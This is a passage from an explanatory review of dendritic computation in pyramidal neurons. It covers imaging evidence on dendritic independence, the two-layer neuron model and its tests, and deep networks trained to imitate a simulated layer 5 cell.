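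Orientation tuning also survives considerable damage to the dendritic tree. In *Contribution of apical and basal dendrites to orientation encoding in mouse V1*, experimenters used a laser to cut dendrites off layer 2/3 neurons in living mice. Removing the apical tuft, the fine branches at the top of the apical dendrite, left the tuning unchanged. The preferred orientation shifted slightly only after a neuron lost two basal dendrites. The tuft result is hard to reconcile with the idea that spikes in the tuft sharpen the tuning, though the remaining branches may have compensated.

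### Evidence that dendrites act separately

The highest estimate of how often dendrites fire comes from Jason Moore, Mayank Mehta and colleagues, who in 2017 reported recordings from fine wires implanted in the cortex of freely moving rats. Some wires picked up a stable signal that resembled the voltage inside a thin dendrite, probably because glia, the brain's supporting cells, had sealed the wire and the dendrite together. These dendrites fired at five to ten times the typical rate of cell bodies in the cortex.

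If that is the normal rate, most dendritic spikes don't produce a spike at the soma, and the neuron's output reflects only a small part of its internal activity. But the wires didn't record from the soma of the same cell, so the group was comparing dendritic spikes with the spikes of other neurons. The group also had to infer from the signal's properties that it came from a dendrite.

Yair Otor, Jackie Schiller and colleagues (2022) imaged calcium in the tufts of layer 5 neurons in the motor cortex of mice performing motor tasks, and found that the pattern of activity within a tuft varied with the neuron's shape. In cells whose apical dendrite split close to the soma, the two halves of the tuft often responded to different combinations of movements. In cells whose apical dendrite split farther from it, the whole tuft tended to become active at once. The number of parts a model needs may therefore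 depend on the shape of the individual cell, even among layer 5 neurons of one broad class.

### Evidence that soma and dendrites act together

In 2019, two groups imaged calcium in layer 5 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that the dendrites were much less independent of the soma. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues found that activity in the soma and at the far end of the apical trunk was highly correlated, and that neither visual stimulation nor running changed this. Valerio Francioni, Zahid Padamsey and Nathalie Rochefort followed the signals further out, into the tuft. Most tuft events spread through the whole tuft and coincided with activity in the trunk and soma, but many events at the soma faded before they reached the tuft.

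Most calcium-imaging studies have also found strong correlations between soma and dendrites during behaviour, according to the review *The dendritic engram*. In the barrel cortex, *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* tracked calcium spikes across whole tufts as mice learned to distinguish two directions of whisker movement. Training with rewards made the tufts more selective for both directions, whereas repeated exposure to the same stimuli did not. Learning can therefore change how a tuft responds even when the tuft acts as one unit.

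Dendrites can be active even when their signals correlate highly with the soma's. Beaulieu-Laroche's group made additional recordings in slices and concluded that the dendritic signals came from local electrical events, set off either by input to the dendrite or by rapid bursts at the soma. If so, dendrites are routinely active, but they could still be fairly simple to model. If the same nonlinear event involves the soma and the dendrites nearly every time, a model might need only one or two units for the whole cell, rather than one for every branch.

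### What calcium signals leave out

In calcium imaging, a fluorescent protein brightens when calcium enters the cell. The signal is large and slow, so it is easy to detect. Keijser and Sadeh (2026), in *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, estimate that a typical calcium event lasts about 100 milliseconds and changes fluorescence by on the order of 100%. A spike lasts about 1 millisecond and changes the fluorescence of a voltage indicator by only about 10%. But calcium imaging misses most subthreshold activity, including inhibition.

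Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), from Adam Cohen's laboratory at Harvard, measured the mismatch between voltage and calcium signals in *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+*. They imaged both signals together in 12 pyramidal neurons of CA2 while mice walked along a virtual track. At 483 micrometres from the soma, they could detect the voltage of a single spike but no calcium signal. Bursts of up to three spikes produced no detectable calcium beyond 350 micrometres. Larger bursts, with at least four spikes on top of a slower depolarisation, produced detectable calcium there 46% of the time, sometimes in one branch but not its neighbour, even though the voltages in the two branches differed only slightly.

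Calcium channels probably account for most of this. Their opening depends steeply on voltage, so a small voltage difference between branches can determine whether much calcium enters. A dendrite can therefore look silent when a spike has just passed through it, and two branches can look independent when their voltages are nearly the same. The second possibility weakens Otor's evidence for separate electrical units in the tuft. Branch-specific calcium could still matter for learning, because it triggers changes in synaptic strength, but it is a poor measure of how the branch contributes to the cell's next spike.

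### Recording the voltage directly

Voltage imaging avoids this problem, and the results from Cohen's laboratory mostly support the view that a neuron has few compartments. Wong-Campos's group imaged the soma and several apical dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in the barrel cortex. In quietly awake mice, subthreshold voltages in branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.50. Noise would have limited the measured correlation to 0.85 even if the voltages had been identical. Under anaesthesia, the correlation was 0.73 out of a possible 0.94.

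Brief events confined to one branch occurred 3.25 times a minute in the awake mice, compared with 77 spikes a minute travelling back from the soma. None of the local events came just before a spike at the soma, so they did not seem to trigger the cell's output. When a puff of air moved the whiskers, almost all the fast dendritic spikes began at the soma. A slower depolarisation followed across the apical dendrites and lasted about 400 milliseconds. It may have been an NMDA spike, although continuing synaptic input could also have contributed.

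These numbers are far from the five to ten dendritic spikes per somatic spike implied by the rat recordings. Differences in species, brain area or behaviour could explain some of the gap. Wong-Campos and colleagues also sampled only about three dendrites per cell, so the whole tree may have produced many more local events than they saw.

When the experimenters used light-activated channels to excite a single branch, the response stayed mostly in that branch. They concluded that the branches shared voltage changes during spontaneous activity mainly because they received similar inputs, rather than because of strong electrical coupling. The same tree might therefore act as several units if its branches received different inputs, as could happen in a more demanding task.

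In area CA2 of the hippocampus, Wu and colleagues found 57 events confined to the dendrites in two hours of recording, all in four of the 12 cells. Isolated calcium events in dendrites were 23 times rarer than calcium events at the soma. CA2 may be unusual, because many of its synapses resist the kind of strengthening that occurs readily in CA1. But voltage imaging in CA1 gave similar results in mice navigating a virtual environment. Two or three compartments (basal dendrites, soma and apical dendrites) accounted for most of the activity, and fast dendritic spikes almost always began with a spike travelling back from the soma. Slow depolarisations in the apical dendrites sometimes followed and drove bursts at the soma, so the apical compartment did affect the cell's output. Other recordings from CA1 have found that isolated dendritic events are common, and the disagreement is unresolved.

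The strongest evidence that dendrites compute independently comes from CA3 neurons. In *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) imaged voltage in the dendrites and somas of place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, as mice navigated a virtual environment. They concluded that the dendritic tree contains several independent computational units whose coupling to the soma depends on the task. Mesa (2026), in the news report *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, writes that when the experimenters moved the rewards, dendrites near the soma changed their preferred locations sooner than distant ones. When they replaced the whole environment, the distant dendrites developed new preferred locations first and the soma followed.

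That delay is difficult to explain if the dendrites only repeat the soma's activity, but it doesn't show that they transform their inputs. CA3 neurons excite one another densely, and the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau, who was not involved in the work, told Mesa that some of the apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. Even a passive branch would have its own preferred location if the neurons connected to it had one. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) also used calcium imaging and found that CA3 dendrites were generally active at the same time as the soma, although less so at greater distances from it.

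### The problem of unmeasured inputs

To tell whether a dendritic branch computes something, researchers have to know what input it received. A large response could mean that the branch amplified a modest input or passed on a large one. No one can yet record all of a neuron's inputs along with its output.

In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026), Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues imaged voltage in individual dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses, while recording from the soma with an electrode. The cells were layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in mice, mostly under anaesthesia. With the soma at rest, 80% of the voltage events in spines had little or no detectable effect there. On average, an event measured 23 mV in the spine, 15 mV in the neighbouring dendrite and 0.6 mV at the soma, where a passive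 cable model predicted 2.7 mV.

Many inputs together had a much larger effect. When an electrical pulse activated synapses across the tree, the soma depolarised by an average of 13 mV, even though the typical spine depolarised by only 5 mV. Dendritic spikes could have contributed, but Cornejo and colleagues accept that ordinary addition of many small inputs might explain the result. They couldn't image synapses on distant branches, so they didn't know how many inputs were adding up. The extra loss of isolated signals is also unexplained, but the most likely causes are inhibition and the leak from ongoing activity, which are both weaker in most slices.

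A newer approach is to image synapses and the dendrite's response together. *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* (Gable, Newman and colleagues, 2026) did this in the tufts of layer 5 neurons while mice licked in a direction indicated by a cue. Dendritic spikes coincided with a rise in synaptic activity that lasted hundreds of milliseconds and was largely specific to the dendrite that fired. So behaving animals do produce roughly the kind of branch-specific input that experimenters had to supply artificially in slices, though it is more spread out in time than the nearly simultaneous pulses used in many slice experiments.

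This still covers only some of the inputs to one part of the cell. A layer 2/3 neuron receives about 8,000 excitatory synapses, as well as inhibitory ones. Recording the voltage along its whole dendritic tree is also still difficult. Voltage indicators need intense light, which usually bleaches them within minutes. *DENDRO*, a method from Antin, Park and colleagues (2025), partly solves this by combining a three-dimensional map of a neuron's shape with two-dimensional video to estimate the voltage throughout the tree. Those estimates would show the neuron's response but not its inputs. Researchers therefore give a biophysical model simulated synaptic activity that resembles activity in a living brain, as Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues did in 2018, and their results depend on how realistic that activity is.

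## The pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network

In a simulated neuron, no input goes unmeasured, because the modeller chooses them all. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel gave a biophysical model of a CA1 pyramidal neuron many different patterns of synaptic input and tried to predict its firing rate with a short formula. The formula treats the cell as a small artificial network with two layers, one for the thin branches that carry most of the excitatory synapses and one for the soma.

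### The formula

Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays low for weak input, rises steeply and then levels off. The soma adds up the branch outputs and converts the total into a firing rate:

bⱼ = s(w₁ⱼx₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼx₂ⱼ + …)

rate = g(α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₘbₘ)

The subscript j numbers the branches from 1 to m. The activity of the first synapse on branch j is x₁ⱼ and its strength is w₁ⱼ, and likewise for the other synapses. The sigmoid is s, and bⱼ is the branch's output. The weight αⱼ sets how strongly that branch affects the soma, and g is a second nonlinear function that represents the cell's threshold and firing. If s were a straight line through zero, the formula would reduce to that of a point neuron, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

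In machine-learning terms, this model is a network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. Its connections are sparser than those of a standard network, where every input reaches every hidden unit, because each synapse acts only on the branch where it sits.

The extra layer lets a cell compute functions that a point neuron can't, even with excitatory inputs alone. Suppose a cell should fire when inputs A and B are active together, or C and D, but not when A is active with C or B with D. No point neuron can do this, because the first two conditions require the four weights to add up to at least twice the threshold, and the other two require them to add up to less than that. A two-layer neuron can do it with A and B on one branch and C and D on another, as long as it takes two active inputs to push a branch up the steep part of its sigmoid. XOR still requires inhibition,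 because when every weight is positive and both layers' functions only rise, an extra input can never lower the output.

### The same synapses in different places

Take a cell with eight identical branches and 32 active synapses of equal strength. Let the output of a branch with n active synapses be

s(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 10)/2))

so that a branch reaches half its maximum output at 10 synapses. Every branch has a weight of 1, and the cell fires at 20 spikes a second for each unit by which the total exceeds 0.5. These values are only for illustration.

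| Arrangement of the 32 synapses | Output of each active branch | Total at the soma | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on each of eight branches | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 8 on each of four branches | 0.27 | 1.10 | 12 |
| 16 on each of two branches | 0.95 | 1.95 | 29 |
| 32 on one branch | 1.00 | 1.05 | 11 |

The totals include 0.007 from each silent branch. A point neuron with equal weights would respond identically in all four cases. This cell stays silent when the synapses are spread over all the branches and fires when they are all on one. But putting them all on one branch wastes many of them, because 16 synapses already bring a branch close to its maximum. The best of the four arrangements fills two branches and leaves the rest silent.

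Scattered input can still fire the cell if there is enough of it. Doubling the active synapses to 64, with eight on every branch, gives about 33 spikes a second, although no branch gets past the middle of its sigmoid. *The kinetics of multibranch integration on the dendritic arbor* describes two similar modes in real CA1 neurons. Many branches together can depolarise the soma enough to fire it without any local spike, or a cluster of inputs can set off a strong response in one or a few branches.

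### The test in a simulated hippocampal cell

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel used a detailed simulation of a neuron with channels throughout its dendrites. The archived code, ModelDB's *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, lists ten ionic currents, including sodium, calcium and potassium currents, along with NMDA receptors and two kinds of inhibitory receptor. They activated dozens of excitatory synapses at high frequency, in different arrangements over the apical dendrites, and recorded how fast the cell fired. They then compared these rates with the formula's predictions.

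The two-layer model explained 94% of the variance in firing rate across input patterns. A one-layer model, in which the branches added their inputs linearly, explained 82%. Most of the variation depended on how much input the cell received, which a point neuron captures well, but the sigmoids cut the unexplained variance by two thirds, from 18% to 6%.

The formula has no time variable and predicts only an average firing rate, so two responses with the same number of spikes count as the same even if the spikes come at different times. The synapses also fired at constant average rates during each trial, so the test didn't measure how the cell responds to input that rises and falls. Poirazi and colleagues acknowledged the first limitation, concluding that the two-layer network may be a useful abstraction to the extent that neurons communicate by average rate.

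Other researchers adopted the abstraction. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes its use in estimating how much a neuron can store, and *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extended it to inhibitory cells. But a formula that fits one simulation of a cell might only reflect that simulation's assumptions.

### The test on real branches

Experimenters can test the two-layer model in a brain slice. It predicts that two inputs to the same branch combine according to a sigmoid, while inputs to different branches add linearly. A cell with a single global nonlinearity would show no such difference.

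Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested this in 2004 on layer 5 pyramidal neurons from young rats. They placed two fine stimulating electrodes next to thin basal dendrites and used calcium imaging to check which synapses each electrode activated. They stimulated the two sites separately and then together, usually with two pulses 20 milliseconds apart, and compared the response at the soma to joint stimulation with the sum of the two separate responses.

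On a single branch, with the electrodes 20 to 40 micrometres apart, weak inputs added linearly. Stronger ones crossed a threshold, which the experimenters defined as the point where the combined response reached 125% of the sum of the individual responses. This happened at an average of 3.3 mV at the soma, and the combined response there was about 260% of the sum. With even stronger stimulation, the combined response fell slightly below the sum, mostly because one or both sites had already triggered a local spike, so combining the inputs added little. The three ranges form the predicted sigmoid. Inputs to different branches added almost linearly, apart from a slight excess with very strong stimulation.

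NMDA receptors caused most of the effect. Drugs that block them made summation within a branch linear or weaker than linear in seven of ten neurons, and reduced the excess over a linear sum by about 80% in the other three. The two inputs still reinforced each other when they arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart, although the effect weakened beyond 15 to 25 milliseconds.

The experiment also showed that a whole branch is too large to be the basic unit. When the two sites were more than about 80 micrometres apart on the same branch, their effects added almost linearly. Much the same was true even at 30 to 50 micrometres if a single branch point lay between them. Polsky and colleagues therefore proposed that each synapse interacts with its neighbours within overlapping, sliding windows a few tens of micrometres long. Mel had described such a neuron in 1992 and called it the clusteron. It is harder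 to analyse than a cell with one sigmoid per branch, and it isn't obvious how many units to count in it. According to Hu and colleagues, the proper size of a dendritic subunit is still debated, with proposals ranging from whole regions of the tree to single spines.

This is good evidence for the first layer of the model, at least in a quiet cell. It is less informative about the second, because the inputs were too weak to make the cell fire and never came from more than two sites at once. Oviedo and Reyes (2012), in *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, injected currents that imitate barrages of synaptic input into the soma and apical dendrite of layer 5 neurons in slices. Small responses added linearly and larger ones more than linearly. Once the cells were firing repeatedly, the rules for adding firing rates became more varied,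 so the behaviour of small voltages may not reliably predict a cell's output.

### Location within a branch

A sigmoid applied to a single total gives the same output whether the synapses are near the soma or near the tip. Behabadi, Polsky and colleagues (2012), in *Location-Dependent Excitatory Synaptic Interactions in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, found in slices and simulations that location does affect the response in the basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons. Input near the tip lowered the amount of input near the soma needed to trigger a local spike, but hardly changed the size of the largest response at the soma. Input near the soma also lowered the threshold for input near the tip, and made the resulting response at the soma considerably larger.

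In 2014, Monika Jadi, Bartlett Mel and colleagues built this into an augmented two-layer model. Its branches compute sigmoids of several variables. With just two zones, the branch output becomes

bⱼ = s(pⱼ, dⱼ)

where pⱼ is the total input near the soma end of branch j and dⱼ the total near the tip. The two totals have different effects on s, so ten near synapses with five far ones need not give the same result as five near with ten far. Behabadi and colleagues suggested a use for this arrangement. One set of inputs could drive the cell, while another set, conveying context, adjusts how strongly it responds.

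Inhibition also fits the two-layer model. *Location-Dependent Effects of Inhibition on Local Spiking in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites* (Jadi, Polsky and colleagues, 2012) found that inhibition at the soma reduced the size of dendritic spikes recorded there but barely changed how easily they started. Inhibition far out on the dendrite made the spikes harder to start but barely changed their size. In the formula, somatic inhibition scales down the weights αⱼ, and distal inhibition shifts the sigmoid of one branch towards higher input.

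The extra variables may not be necessary everywhere. In the smell cortex, *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* found that the response to inputs on one apical dendrite followed a sigmoid that depended little on their location, while inputs to different dendrites interacted much less. Those dendrites come close to the simple subunits of the 2003 model.

### One nonlinearity under lifelike input

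These revisions made the neuron more complicated, but the next major test supported a simpler description. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) asked how much the branch nonlinearities matter when the whole tree receives continuous, fluctuating input. They simulated a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron and adjusted its inputs until the voltage in its dendrites matched recordings that Spencer Smith's group had made in mouse visual cortex. They matched the probability of long depolarisations called plateaus, how quickly the voltage fluctuated, and how often it took each value.

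The model cell had 629 excitatory synapses in 13 groups, each on its own stretch of dendrite. Synapses in a group switched together between a background rate of 5 spikes a second and an active rate of 20. This clustering favours NMDA spikes, so the test wasn't biased against dendritic subunits. A real cell has more than ten times as many excitatory synapses, but the experimenters argued that using more, weaker synapses would barely change how the model cell integrates its inputs.

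To describe the result, they fitted a cascade of subunits that extends the two-layer formula in time and allows more layers. Each incoming spike has an effect that rises and fades as (t/τ) · e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the spike and τ sets the speed. A subunit then computes

yⱼ(t) = weighted sum of the filtered inputs + weighted outputs of the subunits that feed it

rⱼ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(yⱼ(t) − θⱼ)))

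where rⱼ is the output of subunit j and θⱼ is its threshold. The last subunit gives the voltage at the soma. The experimenters removed the mechanism for ordinary spikes from the simulated cell, so that the target was a smooth voltage.

A single subunit explained about 90% of the variance in that voltage, with or without a sigmoid applied to its output. Dividing the tree into 23 subunits in six layers raised this only to 91.5%. When Ujfalussy and colleagues varied the rate, synchrony and clustering of the inputs, linear summation always explained at least 80% of the variance, and at least 90% whenever the dendritic voltages stayed realistic. Adding layers never improved this by more than 2 percentage points. In a simulated CA1 neuron, one subunit with a global nonlinearity explained more than 90%, and five subunits in two layers explained over 95%.

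The active channels still affected the response. A version of the layer 2/3 cell without them was also close to linear, but each excitatory input had a smaller and briefer effect. Under continuous input, then, NMDA receptors seem mostly to make the effect of each input larger and longer, which a weighted sum with suitable filters can capture. The same channels can produce a sharp threshold when the branch is quiet.

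Ujfalussy and colleagues showed that a cell's response to simple stimuli can be a poor guide to its response to lifelike input. When they varied the ratio of NMDA to AMPA conductance, the response to a short burst of neighbouring inputs ranged from weaker than linear to stronger than linear. Yet cells with different ratios responded almost identically to lifelike input, apart from a small constant offset. Two other versions of the cell responded identically to the short burst but quite differently to lifelike input, because the NMDA receptors in one of them became less responsive after repeated activation.

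Adding a second processing speed improved the model's predictions more than increasing the number of dendritic subunits from one to 23. In this arrangement, called multiplexing, every input feeds both a fast and a slow channel, each with its own sigmoid. In a simplified simulation, the channels had time constants of about 6 and 26 milliseconds and roughly corresponded to AMPA and NMDA receptors. So the point neuron model missed something even in this cell, but much of what it missed involved timing rather than the shape of the dendritic tree.

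The finding is limited to a simulated cell whose main nonlinearity came from NMDA receptors. The cascade did worst when dendritic sodium spikes were frequent. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study of CA1 neurons, found that one global nonlinearity was enough to describe the response when those spikes were blocked. The part of the response that depended on the spikes required several subunits whose state changes over time.

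### Why later models needed many layers

A few years after the cascade, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained deep networks to imitate a simulated layer 5 pyramidal neuron. Their best-known network has seven layers, but this doesn't directly contradict either earlier result, because the models had to do different things.

| Model | Simulated cell | What it predicts | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
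| Two-layer model | CA1 | Average firing rate | Dozens of synapses at constant high rates |
| Cascade of subunits | Layer 2/3 | Smooth voltage, with spikes removed | Clustered, fluctuating, matched to recordings |
| Seven-layer network | Layer 5 | Spikes at millisecond resolution, and voltage | Random, over the whole tree |

How well a model performs depends heavily on whether it has to predict voltage, spike counts or exact spike times. Suppose slow changes account for 90% of the variance in a voltage and fast ones, typically about 1 mV in size, account for the other 10%. A model that captures only the slow changes scores 90%. But if the voltage is climbing towards threshold at 0.2 mV per millisecond, an error of 1 mV shifts the crossing by 5 milliseconds. That makes almost no difference to the number of spikes in half a second, but it counts as an error if spike times must be correct to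 the millisecond. When Ujfalussy and colleagues added spiking to their cascade, it predicted spike times with only limited precision. They left open whether the unexplained 5 to 10% of the voltage matters for the circuit.

*Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* simulated a CA1 neuron with inputs to its apical tuft. An ordinary two-layer model accurately predicted the neuron's firing rates, but not its voltage after brief, precisely timed inputs. Predicting that voltage required adding feedback from the output layer to the branches, which shifted the branches' thresholds.

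A model can also score highly and still fail seriously. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to predicting the common sounds, volume and turn-taking of human conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. No one knows whether the last few per cent of a neuron's voltage that the model fails to predict is noise or something as important as the words in a conversation.

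The cells and inputs also differ. A sigmoid that depends only on the current total input cannot represent the long calcium spikes of a layer 5 neuron. Ujfalussy and colleagues also fitted their cascade to one range of inputs at a time, and warned that it is accurate only within that range. A weighted sum may be accurate near the cell's usual operating point but inaccurate elsewhere.

Finally, "layer" means different things in these models. In the two-layer model, a layer is an anatomical stage, and the cascade starts with filters already shaped like a synaptic response. A general-purpose deep network has neither built in and must learn both the timing and the spatial interactions from training examples. Some of its depth may reflect what it has to learn, so a seven-layer network doesn't necessarily mean that signals in the neuron pass through seven stages.

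## Deep networks trained to reproduce a cortical neuron

The seven-layer network came out of a search for the smallest artificial network that can imitate a detailed simulation of a neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random synaptic input to a biophysical model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, recorded when it fired, and trained networks of different sizes to predict the spikes from the input alone. They used the size of the network needed for a good fit as a rough measure of how complex the neuron's input-output function is. The 2020 version is a preprint, and the final version appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 under the same title. The work was done entirely in simulation, although the simulated cell imitates recordings from brain slices.

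### The simulated cell

The target was a model from Hay, Hill and colleagues' *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (2011). It represents a large pyramidal neuron from the deeper part of layer 5 in the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The modellers started from the reconstructed shape of one cell and added ten kinds of ionic current, with properties taken from published experiments. They didn't know the density of each channel in each part of the cell, so they used an evolutionary algorithm that tried many sets of 22 values, mostly channel densities, and kept and recombined the sets that best reproduced the recordings.

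The recordings supplied 20 features to match. Ten described the soma's firing during a steady current, such as its spike rate and the delay before the first spike. The other ten described the interaction that Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann had found between back-travelling spikes and calcium spikes. Models that matched one group of features could fail badly on the other, and only four models matched both acceptably.

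Hay and colleagues tested one of the four models against an experiment they hadn't used for fitting. In real cells, a train of spikes at the soma triggers a calcium spike if the spikes come faster than a critical rate, which averages about 100 a second. The model's critical rate was nearly the same. The model did worse when they put its channel densities into the shapes of two other layer 5 neurons. In one, a brief pulse at the soma triggered a calcium spike without any input to the dendrite. In the other, even the response to a steady current was wrong. The model therefore describes some behaviours of one cell well, but is less reliable for layer 5 neurons in general.

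Hay and colleagues left NMDA spikes out of the 20 features because there was too little data on where NMDA receptors are and how many there are. They also left out local sodium spikes in the dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues added NMDA receptors, using Jahr and Stevens's formula for the magnesium block with a steeper dependence on voltage (0.08 per millivolt instead of 0.062). If the other constants stay the same, the unblocked fraction grows about 19-fold between −70 and −30 mV, instead of eightfold. These receptors caused most of the neuron's complexity, so the result depends heavily on a part of the model that the slice recordings did not constrain.

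### The input

The simulation divides the neuron into 639 compartments. Each compartment has one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 input channels. A real cell has several times as many synapses, so each channel represents all the synapses of one kind on a piece of dendrite. Longer pieces receive more spikes, and the whole neuron receives between 0 and 800 spikes of each kind per 100 milliseconds. The maximum corresponds to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second.

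The input spikes arrived at random times, at rates that varied during each six-second run. For each run, the experimenters randomly chose the timescale of this variation, between 10 and 1,000 milliseconds. This gave the networks a wider range of situations to learn from than constant rates would have. The simulated cell fired about once a second on average.

Beniaguev and colleagues describe this input as similar to that in a living brain, and its overall rates are plausible. Unlike Ujfalussy and colleagues, they did not tune the input to make the voltages in the dendrites match recordings from live animals. The input also carried no information about the outside world. The networks had to learn how the cell responds to almost any input, including combinations that might never occur in an animal.

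### How the network learns

The first step is to divide time into 1-millisecond intervals. Each input is 1 in an interval when a spike arrives and 0 otherwise, so the recent input forms a grid with 1,278 rows and one column per millisecond. The network has to use this grid to produce two numbers for the current millisecond: the probability that the neuron spikes and the voltage at its soma.

The network that worked best was a temporal convolutional network, or TCN. Each unit in its first layer has a filter, which is a grid of weights covering all the inputs over a fixed number of past milliseconds. The unit's activity is

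h(t) = f(b + sum of w(i, d) · x(i, t − d) over all inputs i and delays d)

where x(i, t − d) is 1 if input i had a spike d milliseconds ago, w(i, d) is the weight for that input at that delay, b is a constant and f is a nonlinear function. A filter that looks back 40 milliseconds has about 51,000 weights. The same filter slides along the whole recording and produces one value per millisecond. The second layer then treats the outputs of the first as its inputs and applies filters of its own, and so on up to the last layer. Each layer can therefore detect combinations of the patterns that the layer below detected.

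The weights start out useless, and training improves them in small steps. The network makes predictions for a batch of recordings, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are:

loss = spike loss + c · (squared error of the voltage)

The spike loss is −ln p for a millisecond with a spike and −ln(1 − p) for one without, where p is the probability that the network gave to a spike. If the neuron fires, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a prediction of 0.01 gives 4.6. The constant c sets the weight of the voltage, which in most experiments was about half that of the spikes. Including the voltage probably helps because it gives the network something to learn from during the long stretches when the cell is silent.

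An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces it. The experimenters trained each network this way for two to seven days on a cluster of graphics processors. They used one set of simulations for training, a second for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a third only for the final scores. Beniaguev (2021), in a data set with the same title as the paper, lists test results for 174 networks fitted to three versions of the layer 5 cell.

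### What the scores measure

The main score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Ordinary accuracy would be a misleading measure of spike prediction, because the cell fires about once a second and a model that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9% of milliseconds. Quanta Magazine described the target for the published networks as 99% accuracy at the millisecond level, which almost certainly refers to an AUC of about 0.99. It doesn't mean that the networks predicted 99% of the spikes.

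An AUC of 0.99 is a less demanding standard than it sounds. The cell fires about once a second, so an average second has one millisecond with a spike and 999 without. At an AUC of 0.99, the model scores about ten of the silent milliseconds higher than the one with the spike. To convert the probabilities into a spike train, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a cutoff that counts 0.2% of silent milliseconds as spikes, which adds about two false spikes a second.

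But many of these errors may be near misses. In the preprint's example, a network that predicted every spike exactly 1 millisecond late would get no spike right by this measure, although its spike train would be almost perfect. The researchers therefore also compared the predicted and true spike trains at different time offsets.

The second score is the share of the voltage variance that the network explains:

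explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the voltage)

The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage between spikes, with a typical error of 0.71 mV, which implies that the voltage usually stayed within a few millivolts of its average. A network that always predicted the average voltage would score 0%. The score excludes spikes, whose large voltage changes would otherwise dominate it.

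### From one hidden unit to seven layers

Beniaguev and colleagues first tested the method on a neuron whose input-output function they already knew, a leaky integrate-and-fire model with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. A single hidden unit that received the previous 80 milliseconds of input was enough to reproduce it. The data did not identify which synapses were inhibitory, but the unit learned negative weights for those and positive weights for the rest. The weights were smaller for older inputs and decayed at the same rate as a synaptic potential in the model, so the researchers could infer the model's membrane time constant from them.

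They then moved on to the layer 5 cell, with and without NMDA receptors.

| Simulated neuron | Network that fitted it well | Spike AUC | Typical voltage error | Voltage variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.997 | 1.23 mV | Not given |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 | 0.58 mV | 95.0% |
| Full layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 | 0.71 mV | 94.6% |

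A channel in a TCN corresponds to a unit whose filter slides along the recording. A single hidden unit had matched the integrate-and-fire neuron, but matching the cell without NMDA receptors took one layer of 128 units. On the full cell, a one-layer network of that size reached an AUC of 0.9769. This means that in an average second, the network gives about 23 silent milliseconds a higher score than the true spike, compared with nine for the seven-layer network. Fully connected networks, which process the input history only in their first layer, did not fit the full cell well at any depth or width tested.

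For comparison, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron directly to the same data. It reached an AUC of 0.9117, which means that, on average, about 88 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds rank above a given spike. This gives a rough idea of how much of the cell's spike timing a point neuron fails to reproduce. The TCN needs about 10 million weights to do better, against 1,280 for the point neuron, but the TCN still runs several orders of magnitude faster than the biophysical simulation.

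The published version gives a depth of five to eight layers, replacing the preprint's figure of seven. According to Quanta Magazine, the networks had up to 256 units per layer, and most had about 1,000 units in total. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the group works, gives a total of 600 to 900. The difference isn't important, because several combinations of depth and width reached the target. David Beniaguev told Quanta that he had expected three or four layers to be enough.

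A single branch was much easier to imitate than the whole neuron. The researchers took the layer 2/3 neuron that Branco, Clark and Häusser had modelled, put nine excitatory synapses with NMDA receptors on one basal branch, and trained networks to predict the voltage at the soma. One layer with four hidden units was enough. If every branch worked independently, a wide, shallow network with a few units per branch might reproduce the whole tree, much as in the two-layer model. The depth of the network for the full cell must then come either from interactions between parts of the tree or from the difficulty of finding a shallow solution by training. The preprint's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

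### What the NMDA receptors contribute

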